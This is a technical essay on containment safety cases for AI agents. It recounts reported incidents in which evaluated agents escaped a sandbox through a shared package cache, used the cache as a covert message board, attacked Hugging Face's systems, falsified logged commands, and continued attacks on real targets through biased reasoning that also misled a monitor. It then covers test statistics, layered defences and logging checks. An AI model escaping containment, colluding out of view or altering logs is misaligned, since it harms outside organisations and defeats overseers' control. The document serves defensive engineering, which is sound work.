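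It is easy to overestimate what the filter guarantees, as when files left Claude Cowork through an approved address. Suppose a sandbox may contact only service B, and B may contact the whole internet. The filter guarantees that all traffic from the sandbox goes to B, but claiming that the sandbox cannot reach the internet also requires a guarantee that B never passes on a request outside its job. If B has a flaw, the sandbox may in the worst case reach everything B can reach.

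### The package cache at OpenAI

OpenAI ran each agent's code in its own container and controlled the network separately. The evaluation, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. The containers had no direct internet access. Agents need to install software packages, so OpenAI let the containers contact Artifactory, a JFrog package cache that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the cache had its own internet access for the limited purpose of fetching packages.

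In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) called this environment "highly isolated". That was accurate only if the cache could do nothing but fetch packages, and a previously unknown flaw allowed it to do more. Between 11 and 13 July, agents looking for help with their tasks compromised parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets.

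OpenAI's own network controls worked as intended for direct traffic. On 9 July, an agent gained control of the virtual machine around its container and tried to connect to the internet, but the controls blocked it. The agent then got out through the cache. An engineer who tested the controls that day would have found them working, even though the containment claim they supported was already false.

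The same assumption had failed before. Agents first reached the internet through the cache on 26 May, and a month later they took administrator control of it. On 5 and 6 July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, rebuilt the cache and reported the flaw to JFrog, and on 7 July it resumed the evaluations. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt cache failed on 6 July, but agents succeeded again just after midnight on 8 July.

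The repair fixed a known problem with the cache but gave OpenAI no new evidence that the cache was secure. A tester who repeated the known attempts on 6 July would have seen them fail and might have concluded that the sandbox was sealed, less than two days before an agent showed that it was not.

OpenAI concluded that blocking direct internet access was not enough to contain workloads that could still reach and exploit shared services. It has since moved high-risk code into virtual machines behind two separate layers of network control.

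Containers also depend on the kernel beneath them. On 19 July, in a separate series of events inside OpenAI's research network, agents escaped a container because its kernel had a publicly known flaw. OpenAI was still running a version for which the supplier's promise was known to be false.

The imagined platform could easily have the same weakness. If its agents write small programs to analyse customers' accounts, the developer may let them use one internal package cache and still record claim D (the agent cannot reach the internet) as true. The filter's settings would support the claim, but the developer would also need evidence about the cache, which probably belongs to another team and may not appear in the sandbox's description.

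### Agents that were supposed to work alone

OpenAI also intended the agents in these evaluations to work separately. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from the non-profit Redwood Research, found that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched had been communicating. They used the package cache as a message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had found the board and sent over a thousand messages. About 700 of the 1,200 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

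To do this, the agents needed only the minimal permissions that let them install packages, not a flaw to exploit. As METR understands it, the cache's makers did not design it to keep different users' activity apart. OpenAI also designed many containers to share the same login for the earlier version of the cache. Each container's guarantees about the files and programs on its own machine could therefore hold while the agents inside exchanged notes through a service that all of them could use.

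OpenAI's two isolation claims failed for different reasons. JFrog's software had a flaw that let agents reach the internet, which JFrog could repair. But OpenAI had also inferred one kind of separation from another, and even a flawless cache might still have let agents communicate, because nobody had promised that it would stop them.

On the imagined platform, information about one customer could reach a copy of the agent that works for another if the copies share a cache that accepts files. This could happen even if no agent ever reached the internet. None of the four claims in the platform's table rules it out, so the developer would first have to notice that a claim was missing.

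METR's investigation also bears on claim C (every action is in the log). In about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, agents made the record show a different command from the one that ran, though always on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile without knowing which records each refers to. Either way, a durable store can preserve a false entry, so a developer should do the logging outside the environment that the agent controls.

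METR's figures are good evidence of the scale but not exact counts. Three researchers spent six days in total at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many extremely long, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. Their data was missing a small fraction of the communication. Their work also did not cover later attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure by the agents under study, or OpenAI's response.

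### Machines that were online by mistake

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which a model could have obtained internet access, and found three incidents across six runs. In each incident, a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The earliest happened in April. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day.

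An outside company, Irregular, had built the evaluations, which asked the model to retrieve a hidden piece of text from a fictional target. The test machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, not because anything in the test environment had broken. Anthropic's prompt told the model that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, and neither company knew that this was false.

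Axios has corrected *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* to note that, by Anthropic's account, the models did not "escape", a word that would imply a barrier had failed. Irregular told Axios that its own investigation was continuing. In July, Anthropic did not say which company had misunderstood what, but wrote that it would approach the repairs as if it were responsible.

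The open connection also made other design choices dangerous. In one evaluation, the fictional target had the same name as a real company's website. This would have been harmless on a sealed network, where the name could not have led to the real site. In all three incidents, the prompt set no limits on where the model could search. The designers could reasonably think such limits unnecessary if the machines were offline, so they had in effect relied on an unverified promise of isolation in place of several other precautions.

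Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. This brought the total to seven runs. The July search had missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, and staff found them in August while collecting material for METR.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from evaluations unrelated to hacking. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This search provides much stronger evidence than the first, but it could still miss internet contact that left no recognisable trace in the transcript or that Claude misjudged.

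All four incidents occurred in evaluations from the same partner, where one misunderstanding removed the network barrier from several tests. They were therefore a common-cause failure rather than four independent failures of isolation.

### Would a test have found the fault?

Engineers at OpenAI relied on a component that did not behave as they expected, while engineers at Anthropic relied on a barrier that was not there. A different kind of check before the evaluations began could have helped in each case.

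| What the company believed | What was wrong | A check that could have revealed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: containers cannot reach the internet | The package cache had an unknown flaw | An expert search for flaws in the cache, with no certainty of success |
| OpenAI: agents cannot communicate | The cache was never designed to separate its users | Leave a harmless file from one container and look for it from another |
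| Anthropic: the test machines are offline | The machines were connected | Try to open an outside connection from each machine |

An engineer could do either of the last two checks in minutes, without knowing anything about AI, and get a clear answer. In the cache case, a simple connection test would have passed, because direct connections were impossible. Only someone trying to attack the cache could have found the flaw. An agent that keeps searching for a way out is also a much harsher test than ordinary use.

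A careful reading of the supplier's documentation might also have revealed the communication problem. It would not have helped with Anthropic's machines, because even a perfect specification of an isolated network can't show whether someone has switched the isolation on. In safety-case terms, Anthropic's argument rested on the weakest kind of assurance, a belief about what a partner had done.

The incident at OpenAI also involved a product whose isolation apparently held. Agents took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud platform, and used it as a base. They could do this because the application didn't require a login. OpenAI quotes Modal as saying that its platform and isolation "were not compromised in any way". Modal promised to keep its customers apart, and a customer leaving its own application open didn't break that promise.

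### Why detection took so long

OpenAI had several warnings before it understood what was happening:

| Date | What people or monitoring tools noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage were not aware of the board or its significance |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged unusual scanning of the research network. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and to the cache | On-call staff advised that the evaluation did not need to stop |
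| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of the cache | OpenAI rebuilt the cache and resumed the evaluations two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with the cache | OpenAI investigated, began stopping the evaluations and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The monitoring tools worked on 27 June, and the responders identified the message board, but the step from an alert to a decision failed. The July responders treated the problem as a break-in to one server and repaired that server. They lacked the information from May that would have shown them a wider failure of containment.

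Hugging Face was the first to find the intrusion on its systems, and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. Three days after that, OpenAI found that its agents were the likely intruders.

OpenAI says the monitoring it has since deployed, which reads agents' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the developers already knew what to look for when the monitoring was deployed. An alert would also have helped only if the response had been better than the one on 27 June.

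Anthropic had fewer warnings, mainly because it did little monitoring. It monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but in general it only ran automated reviews of a sample of transcripts afterwards. The two affected organisations it could reach in July had not noticed anything either.

Sampling was unlikely to catch the six runs found in July, which were about one in 23,500 of those reviewed. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance (1 − 0.99⁶) of including at least one of them, and a 10% sample would have missed all six slightly more than half the time. These sample sizes are only illustrations, because Anthropic didn't publish its own. A connection test on each machine would have found the fault before the first run, whether or not any model ever used the connection.

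Reading the right transcript might not have been enough. Anthropic tested new monitors that check a model's reasoning for sabotage and recklessness after a run. They missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. The false statement in the prompt could therefore mislead both the model and the software checking it. A log of network traffic would not have had this weakness, and Anthropic acknowledged that both companies could have reviewed such logs more thoroughly. Its newer monitors, which act while the model is working, reliably caught the behaviour.

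Transcripts existed in all these cases, so the logging guarantee that claim C relies on held. But a record helps to contain an agent only if someone reads it in time, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* argues that legal duties to report incidents begin when a company knows about them, and that Anthropic's search shows how expensive it can be to find out.

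### Was it only a configuration failure?

In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the model's tendency to act as its developers intend. The models had been told to attack a target and that everything they could reach was simulated. The Next Web similarly interprets the later evidence as a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models.

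By 31 August, Anthropic no longer regarded the incidents as "operational issues alone". In its September assessment, it named two problems with the models' behaviour. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence to justify carrying on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to continue with a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic also conceded that its July claims about what the models believed had been too strong, because it had relied on what the models said.

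The researchers reran the models from various points in the original transcripts, sometimes after changing the evidence the models saw. Mythos 5 generally carried on when the researchers made it clearer that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model had stopped its attack in the original run, which Anthropic welcomed in July as a hopeful sign, but it continued in most of the reruns.

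Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it was reachable from the exercise network. The model thus took the network boundary to mark what it was allowed to attack. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of attempts, compared with roughly 30% for the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. OpenAI measured a larger effect from changing the software around the model. In its tests, agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness. The companies designed these simulations and tests after the incidents, so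 the rates may not carry over to new situations.

Both companies also found that the tasks had contributed to the failures. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents with no legitimate way to succeed looked for other ways. Anthropic now asks its partners to confirm that every task has a solution. This is a reasonable precaution, but a platform can't rely on it in ordinary use, where customers will sometimes ask an agent for something impossible.

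The evidence about the models' behaviour is convincing, but it doesn't weaken the case against the configuration. Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Containment is supposed to limit an agent whatever its model outputs, so a developer can't support claim D by pointing to a better-behaved model. Good behaviour matters for a different claim, about how much harm follows when a barrier fails or doesn't exist.

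The UK's AI Security Institute reported a case of the latter kind in August. Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet during a test, but the institute had deliberately given it internet access, so no network guarantee could have failed. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) adds milder examples, such as a model that submitted a sensitive form on a real website and others that worked around restrictions on data. Anthropic considers these cases much less serious than the earlier ones and reports minimal effects. The cases suggest that the behaviour also occurred outside one partner's misconfigured tests.

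The July incidents neither contradict nor support Anthropic's finding that no model broke out of the company's own sandbox tools to reach outside systems in recent internal evaluations. The incidents took place in a partner's environment, where the way out was already open.

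## How much confidence can passed tests and extra layers justify?

Three attempts to get past OpenAI's rebuilt package cache failed, but agents got past it less than two days later. Even if those three attempts had been a random sample of everything an agent might try, their failure would have been compatible with up to 63% of such attempts succeeding.

### What a run of clean tests shows

Let p be the probability that a system fails in one test. If the tests are independent, the chance that all n of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of p as ruled out if it would produce such a clean run less than 5% of the time. The limit follows in three steps:

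1. (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
2. n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3
3. p ≈ 3/n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small

After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability is about 3/n. To show that a system fails less than 1 time in 10,000, a tester therefore needs about 30,000 clean tests. Running 10,000 is not enough, because a system that fails exactly 1 time in 10,000 would pass all of them 37% of the time.

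Here n is the number of independent chances to fail, which may be far smaller than the number of operations in a test. Suppose a tester writes 10,000 entries to the audit log and crashes the server 60 times, and no entry disappears. For the claim that the log survives a crash, n is 60 and the bound is 5% per crash. The number of entries written between crashes hardly affects the bound.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 is good enough depends on how often the system has to work. If testing one stop order on the imagined platform takes ten seconds, 30,000 tests take three and a half days, and the company may give only a few real stop orders a year. But at 20 actions a second, that rate would mean more than 170 failed actions a day. To show a rate below one in a billion, or about one failure every 19 months, the company would need three billion clean tests, which would take almost five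 years at 20 a second.

### Why testing can't show very low failure rates

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered requirements such as fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. They calculated that if an observer with no prior opinion sees a system run for t₀ hours without failure, the probability that it will survive another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A thousand hours without failure therefore give only even odds of another thousand. For even odds of a billion hours without failure, the observer would first have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

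An observer who already trusts the software needs less testing to be confident in it, but then most of the confidence comes from the earlier trust. Littlewood and Strigini think such trust is seldom justified. They consider a development method that nobody knew anything about beforehand and that has succeeded in all of n projects, and estimate the probability that it will succeed on the next project as (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, the chance of failure is still 1 in 12.

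Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion at NASA the same year in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers would wait 1.14 million years on average to see a failure with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that rarely have to act but can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait with one copy falls to 1.3 years. A stop flag is closer to these systems than to flight control.

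Finding and fixing faults doesn't overcome the limit, because the faults that remain rarely cause errors. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so testers have to build up a failure-free record again after each fix.

Computers have become much faster since then, and Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that engineers can now run far more simulated tests. But they point out that other doubts then become more important, such as whether the test software works and whether it recognises a wrong answer. Jepsen's broken function for killing processes is an example, since a million "crashes" that never happened would add nothing to n. Littlewood and Strigini also deny having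 set a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, though later writers often assume they did. They say the limit depends on the system and on the evidence engineers can collect about it.

### The probability that there is no fault at all

Littlewood and Strigini argue that proofs, careful development and simple designs are evidence for a "probability of perfection", the probability that the software contains no fault that could ever make it fail in the relevant way. This evidence doesn't directly support a particular failure rate.

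This difference matters over long use. If a gateway has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on each order, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 orders. If the developer can instead justify 99% confidence that the gateway has no faults, the chance that a fault ever makes it fail is at most 1%, however many orders it handles. Reaching 99% requires a very simple gateway, a good specification and probably a proof, but not centuries of testing.

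Justifying the 99% is the hard part. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody systematically recorded how often a property that engineers had "proved" turned out to be false. Without such records, an assessor has to rely mainly on judgement.

### Multiplying layers

Developers often add a second barrier instead of trying to perfect the first. If two barriers each fail 1 time in 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). Showing each barrier's rate takes only about 300 tests without a failure, so 600 tests appear to be enough to show what would otherwise take 30,000.

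Now suppose that a tenth of each barrier's failures come from a shared cause that defeats both:

1. The shared cause occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001.
2. Each barrier fails for its own reasons with probability 0.009.
3. Both fail separately at the same time with probability 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081.
4. The total is 0.001 + 0.000081 = 0.001081, or about 1 in 900.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third barrier with the same weakness barely helps.

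| Barriers | All fail, if independent | All fail, if a tenth of failures share a cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 900 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 1 in 1,000 |

With two barriers, reducing the portion of failures they share from a tenth to a hundredth would lower the chance that both fail to about 1 in 5,000. A developer would therefore gain much more by looking for shared settings, logins and suppliers than by adding a third barrier. At Anthropic, one flag switched off both a filter and the log that was supposed to reveal the filter's mistakes, so the shared portion for that cause was 100%.

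Testing can't easily show that the shared portion is small. Butler and Finelli imagine three programs that vote on each answer, each failing once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, two of them should fail together about 3 times in 10 billion hours. If the true rate were once in 10 million hours, testers could run the system for 100 years and most likely never see a joint failure. They might conclude that the programs fail independently and understate the risk by a factor of about 300.

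### Twenty-seven programs for one task

N-version programming, in which separately written programs vote on an answer, dates from the 1970s. Its supporters hoped that different programmers would make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked alone, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a reference program.

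Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those inputs. If the programs had failed independently, there would have been about 127 joint failures, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Knight and Leveson's test statistic was 100.51, and any value above 2.33 would have rejected independence at the 99% level.

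Some students had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the second case. But programs can fail together even without sharing a mistake, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose a tenth of inputs are hard, and two programs each fail on a tenth of the hard ones and on no others. Each program fails on 1 in 100 inputs overall. Both fail together on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of inputs, or 1 in 1,000, which is ten times the rate expected if their failures were independent across all inputs.

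Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and his former students strongly criticized the experiment. They objected that the programmers were students, the task was small, 200 acceptance tests were too few, and the experiment lacked the disciplined process that the method requires. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson pointed out that the critics' own experiments had also used students and that, where the critics had published failure rates, their programs were less reliable than Knight and Leveson's. They added that the most experienced programmer at one university had made errors that coincided with those of a student at the other who had no professional experience. A later NASA study of 20 programs, in which one of the critics took part, also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

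The objection that the programs were small still has some force, since they had at most about a thousand lines. But Knight and Leveson had claimed only that independence failed for this task, and their critics had no measurements showing that it held elsewhere. On average, a vote among three of their programs still reduced the failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have fallen to about 0.000001.

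In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. They used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, and in about two thirds of the possible trios the vote never failed.

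Using different languages made surprisingly little difference to joint failures. Shape of Code counted the inputs on which two or more programs in the same language failed, and found 426 for Pascal, 424 for Python and 424 for Rust. There were only 429 such inputs in total, so at least 416 must have made two or more programs fail in every language. Ron and colleagues traced most errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, which all the programs shared.

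The same problem affects developers who use one model to check another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors are more strongly correlated if the models are accurate or come from the same developer. Using models from different providers is only a partial remedy, because they also choose the same wrong answers more often than chance, according to research cited in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026).

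### A simple second layer

Multiplying probabilities across layers is easier to defend if one of the layers may be perfect. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (2012), drawing on work on Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. Its main protection system had about 100,000 lines of code, while its backup was much simpler and didn't depend on software. Either system could shut down the reactor.

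Let PA be the probability that the complicated main system fails when it has to act, and PB the probability that its simple backup contains any fault. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst, that a faulty backup fails whenever the main system does. Even then, the probability that both fail is at most PA × PB. The multiplication is valid because a difficult emergency may make the main system more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the backup contains a fault.

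They add a term C for causes common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement. With plausible values for a well-built system, the bound is:

C + PA × PB = 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00002, or 1 in 50,000

If engineers improved both PA and PB to 0.0001, the product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000 because of C.

On the imagined platform, the workers' check of the stop flag could be the complicated layer, and a gateway that refuses requests from an old period of operation could be the simple one. The gateway only has to compare two numbers, so proving it correct is realistic. But both layers depend on the stop order getting through, so an overload that blocks the order belongs in C.

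### Random faults and an agent that searches

All these figures depend on the tests resembling actual use. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that a prediction from test results is valid only if the test cases are statistically representative of operation. They knew of no way to calculate the failure rate in one environment from the rate measured in another.

Unlike random faults, a capable agent pursuing a goal may look for weak points, so a failure rate measured with random requests may not apply to it. Suppose one in a million possible requests to a package cache triggers a flaw that opens a route to the internet. A tester who sends 30,000 random requests has a 97% chance of seeing no failure, and would report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. That estimate is correct for random requests. But an agent that reads error messages and tries variations might find the flaw after fifty attempts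 and then use it every time. The failure rate would then rise from one in a million to nearly 100%, with no change to the software.

A failure rate measured under random faults is therefore neither an upper bound on how often a searching agent will succeed nor even a rough estimate of it. A failure found under random faults still matters, since an agent could find it too, but a run with no failures is weak evidence of what a search would reveal.

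Layers also protect less against an agent than against random faults, which have to defeat two barriers at the same time. An agent can get through one, keep its position and then study the next. In Littlewood and Rushby's example, an agent that can make the complicated layer fail at will raises that layer's probability of failure, PA, to 1. The bound then rises from 1 in 50,000 to about 1 in 100, and nearly all of that comes from the possibility that the simple layer has a fault.

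The probability of perfection is more reliable against an agent, because no agent can exploit a fault that doesn't exist. But the specification must cover every route the agent might try. seL4's proof of confidentiality, for example, doesn't cover leaks through timing.

Tests by attackers are more relevant than random ones, but they provide few independent trials. If 30 independent attackers fail to get out, then by the 3/n rule, the success rate for similar attackers could still be as high as about 10%. Thirty copies of one model are not independent, and the next model may be better at finding flaws.

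### Where random faults are still the right model

Much of the control infrastructure fails for reasons unrelated to an agent's goals, such as power cuts. The double refund happened without anyone looking for a weakness. It is therefore usually reasonable to model failures of the audit log, the stop flag and the approval store as random crashes and network faults, as long as the agent can't influence them.

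| Part | Failures that random faults represent well | When they become the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| Audit log | Power cuts, crashes, damaged disks | The agent can reach the log's machines or alter what it records |
| Stop flag | Lost messages, outdated copies, frozen workers | The agent can deliberately overload the store |
| Approval store | Retries, workers acting at the same time | The agent can time its requests to exploit a conflict |
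| Sandbox and network filter | Crashes that leave the filter switched off | The agent has a reason to look for a way out |

Testers crash servers far more often than normal use does, so a developer should measure the log's risk of losing entries per crash and multiply it by the number of crashes expected in service. If the log survives 300 test crashes without losing an entry, the upper bound on that risk is 1% per crash. With four real crashes a year, the developer should expect at most one crash with lost entries every 25 years, provided that the test crashes included the kinds that real servers suffer, such as every server losing power at once.

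## What must a safety argument show before it may use a component's guarantee?

An estimate such as "at most one crash with lost entries every 25 years" is useful in a safety case only if readers know which database version, settings and kinds of crash it covers. Older industries use contracts and safety manuals to keep such details with a supplier's promise. An AI developer could do the same with a short form for each component guarantee that a containment claim relies on:

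| Entry | What the developer writes down |
|---|---|
| Exact promise | What the component does, in words precise enough for a test to contradict |
| Version and configuration | Everything that could change the promise, including client libraries, as read from the running system |
| Fault model | The faults under which the promise must hold, and those it leaves out |
| Who tested it, and how | The testers, their method, the date and who paid |
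| Known exceptions | Cases in which the promise does not apply |
| How a breach would be noticed | A signal that does not come from the component itself |
| What the system does then | An automatic response, and the person who decides when to resume |

Suppliers can help with the first five entries. Jepsen, for example, lists every analysis with its date and the version tested. The last two entries depend on the platform, so only its developer can fill them in. An entry can also be "nobody" or "unknown", which at least shows readers where the argument lacks evidence.

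### Claim C: every action is in the log

A weak argument for claim C cites little besides the database's manual. The strong argument below uses test results invented for the imagined platform.

| Entry | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Exact promise | "The log is durable" | An acknowledged entry is never lost, and workers act only after the acknowledgement |
| Version and configuration | PostgreSQL | PostgreSQL 18.4 on two servers. Each commit waits until both have it on disk. A program reads the live settings every hour |
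| Fault model | Not stated | Crashes, network splits, and power loss on one or both servers. A fire that destroys both is left out |
| Who tested it, and how | The manual | The platform's engineers cut the power to a copy of the system 300 times under full load and lost no acknowledged entry |
| Known exceptions | None | Refunds that staff make by hand on the bank's website |
| How a breach would be noticed | Someone would see a gap | An hourly comparison of the log with the records of the payment, subscription and email services |
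| What the system does then | Not stated | Workers start no new actions until a named engineer has explained the difference |

Workers have to write the log entry before they act. If a worker paid first and crashed before writing the entry, the log would be missing a payment. If it writes the entry first, a crash can only leave an entry for a payment that never happened. Someone has to investigate such an entry, but it doesn't make claim C false.

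The engineers inject faults into a copy with the same versions, settings and load as the live system. They cut the power because killing only the database program would be too weak a test. They can check the test by turning off the forced flush to disk on the copy. If 300 power cuts still lose nothing, the test can't detect the fault it is meant to find. If entries do disappear, the earlier clean result counts as evidence, and the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 1% on the risk of loss per power cut.

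### Why the log needs a check from outside

*End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) explains why reliable parts are not enough, using the example of a program that copies a file from one computer to another. The disk at either end may damage the file, software may copy it incorrectly, the network may lose part of it, or a computer may crash halfway. Programmers could try to make every step reliable, but they would depend on many programs other people wrote.

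The alternative is for the two computers at the ends to check the finished copy. Computer B reads the copy back from its disk, calculates a checksum (a short number derived from the contents) and sends the checksum to A. If it matches the original file's checksum, the transfer is complete; otherwise, A sends the file again. This comparison catches damage from any step, including damage whose cause nobody thought of.

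Saltzer and colleagues describe a network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that checked data on every hop between gateways, the computers that connected local networks. Programmers relied on these checks and assumed that the network was reliable, but nothing protected the data while it was inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted many of an operating system's source files. The files' owners had to correct them by hand from old listings.

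For claim C, the two ends are the log and the service that carried out the action. The platform performs about 1.7 million actions a day. If a fault lost one entry in a million, a test with 10,000 entries would miss it 99% of the time, but the hourly comparison would find one or two missing entries a day. The comparison would also reveal a payment by a program that never wrote to the log, which no test of the database could do.

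The database's acknowledgement can't replace this comparison. The ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, confirmed every message it delivered, but Saltzer and colleagues report that this was of little use to applications. They needed confirmation that the receiving computer had acted on the message, which only the receiving program could provide. Similarly, an acknowledged log entry shows that the database stored a worker's statement, but not that the bank made the payment.

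The agents must also be unable to alter the outside record, since METR found that some agents had tried to tamper with logs in the Hugging Face incident. An agent that could change both the log and the bank's list could make them match.

Good components still matter under the end-to-end argument. If a network loses one message in 100, a file of 100 messages arrives complete only 37% of the time, so Saltzer and colleagues accept that making the lower layers more reliable is worthwhile for speed. The imagined platform has a stronger reason to need good components, because a damaged file can be sent again but a refund issued without a log entry has already gone. The hourly comparison detects a breach only after it happens, so the database's guarantee is still needed to prevent one. At 20 actions a second, up to 72,000 actions may take place between comparisons.

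### Claim D: the agent cannot reach the internet

The weak argument for claim D resembles what Anthropic believed about its partner's test machines. The strong argument uses different evidence and a different design, in which the agents have a package store that isn't connected to the internet. These results are invented too.

| Entry | Weak argument | Strong argument |
|---|---|---|
| Exact promise | "The sandbox has no internet access" | Code in the sandbox can contact only the package store and the model's interface, and neither passes requests on |
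| Version and configuration | The standard sandbox | The sandbox image, the filter's rules and the package store's version, read from the running machines before each task |
| Fault model | Not stated | A crashed filter, wrong settings, and an agent that takes control of the sandbox or the package store |
| Who tested it, and how | The supplier's documentation and a colleague's assurance | An automatic connection check before each task. An outside team and the current model each spent a week trying to get out |
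| Known exceptions | "Package installation only" | Staff add new packages to the store once a week |
| How a breach would be noticed | Someone would read the transcripts | A second filter, which the sandbox cannot change, reports every forbidden attempt |
| What the system does then | Not stated | The platform disconnects the sandbox, ends the task and alerts an engineer |

A connection check must show that a forbidden connection fails because the filter blocked it. If the address on the other side happens to be offline, the attempt will fail even from an open sandbox. The company therefore needs its own test server on the internet and several attempts:

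| Attempt | Required result | Meaning of any other result |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox to test server | Fails | The sandbox can reach the internet |
| Ordinary office computer to test server | Succeeds | The server is down, so the sandbox's failure to reach it proves nothing |
| Sandbox to package store | Succeeds | The sandbox's network may be broken, so the block may disappear when someone repairs it |
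| Package store to test server | Fails | A flaw in the store could open a route to the internet |
| Sandbox to test server, with the filter deliberately stopped on a copy | Fails | A crash of the filter would open the sandbox |

A program can make the first four attempts before every task. It should make them from the same machine, account and network as the agent's code, since a check from a similar machine would provide little evidence about the one in use.

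No connection check can rule out an unknown flaw in a permitted service. OpenAI writes that it had "tested and validated" the sandbox its agents escaped. In its first public statement, OpenAI named the exception that failed, package installation through third-party software. When a known exception is another component, it needs its own form, with a fault model that includes an agent attacking it. The form for OpenAI's package cache would have needed an entry stating that an agent in control of the cache could reach the internet.

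### Failing closed

A system fails closed if it refuses to act whenever it can't establish that an action is allowed, and fails open if it acts anyway. For claim C, failing closed means that a worker whose log entry gets no acknowledgement does not pay. The entry may not have reached the database, so the worker sends it again under the same number and waits. If the first entry did arrive, the duplicate does no harm.

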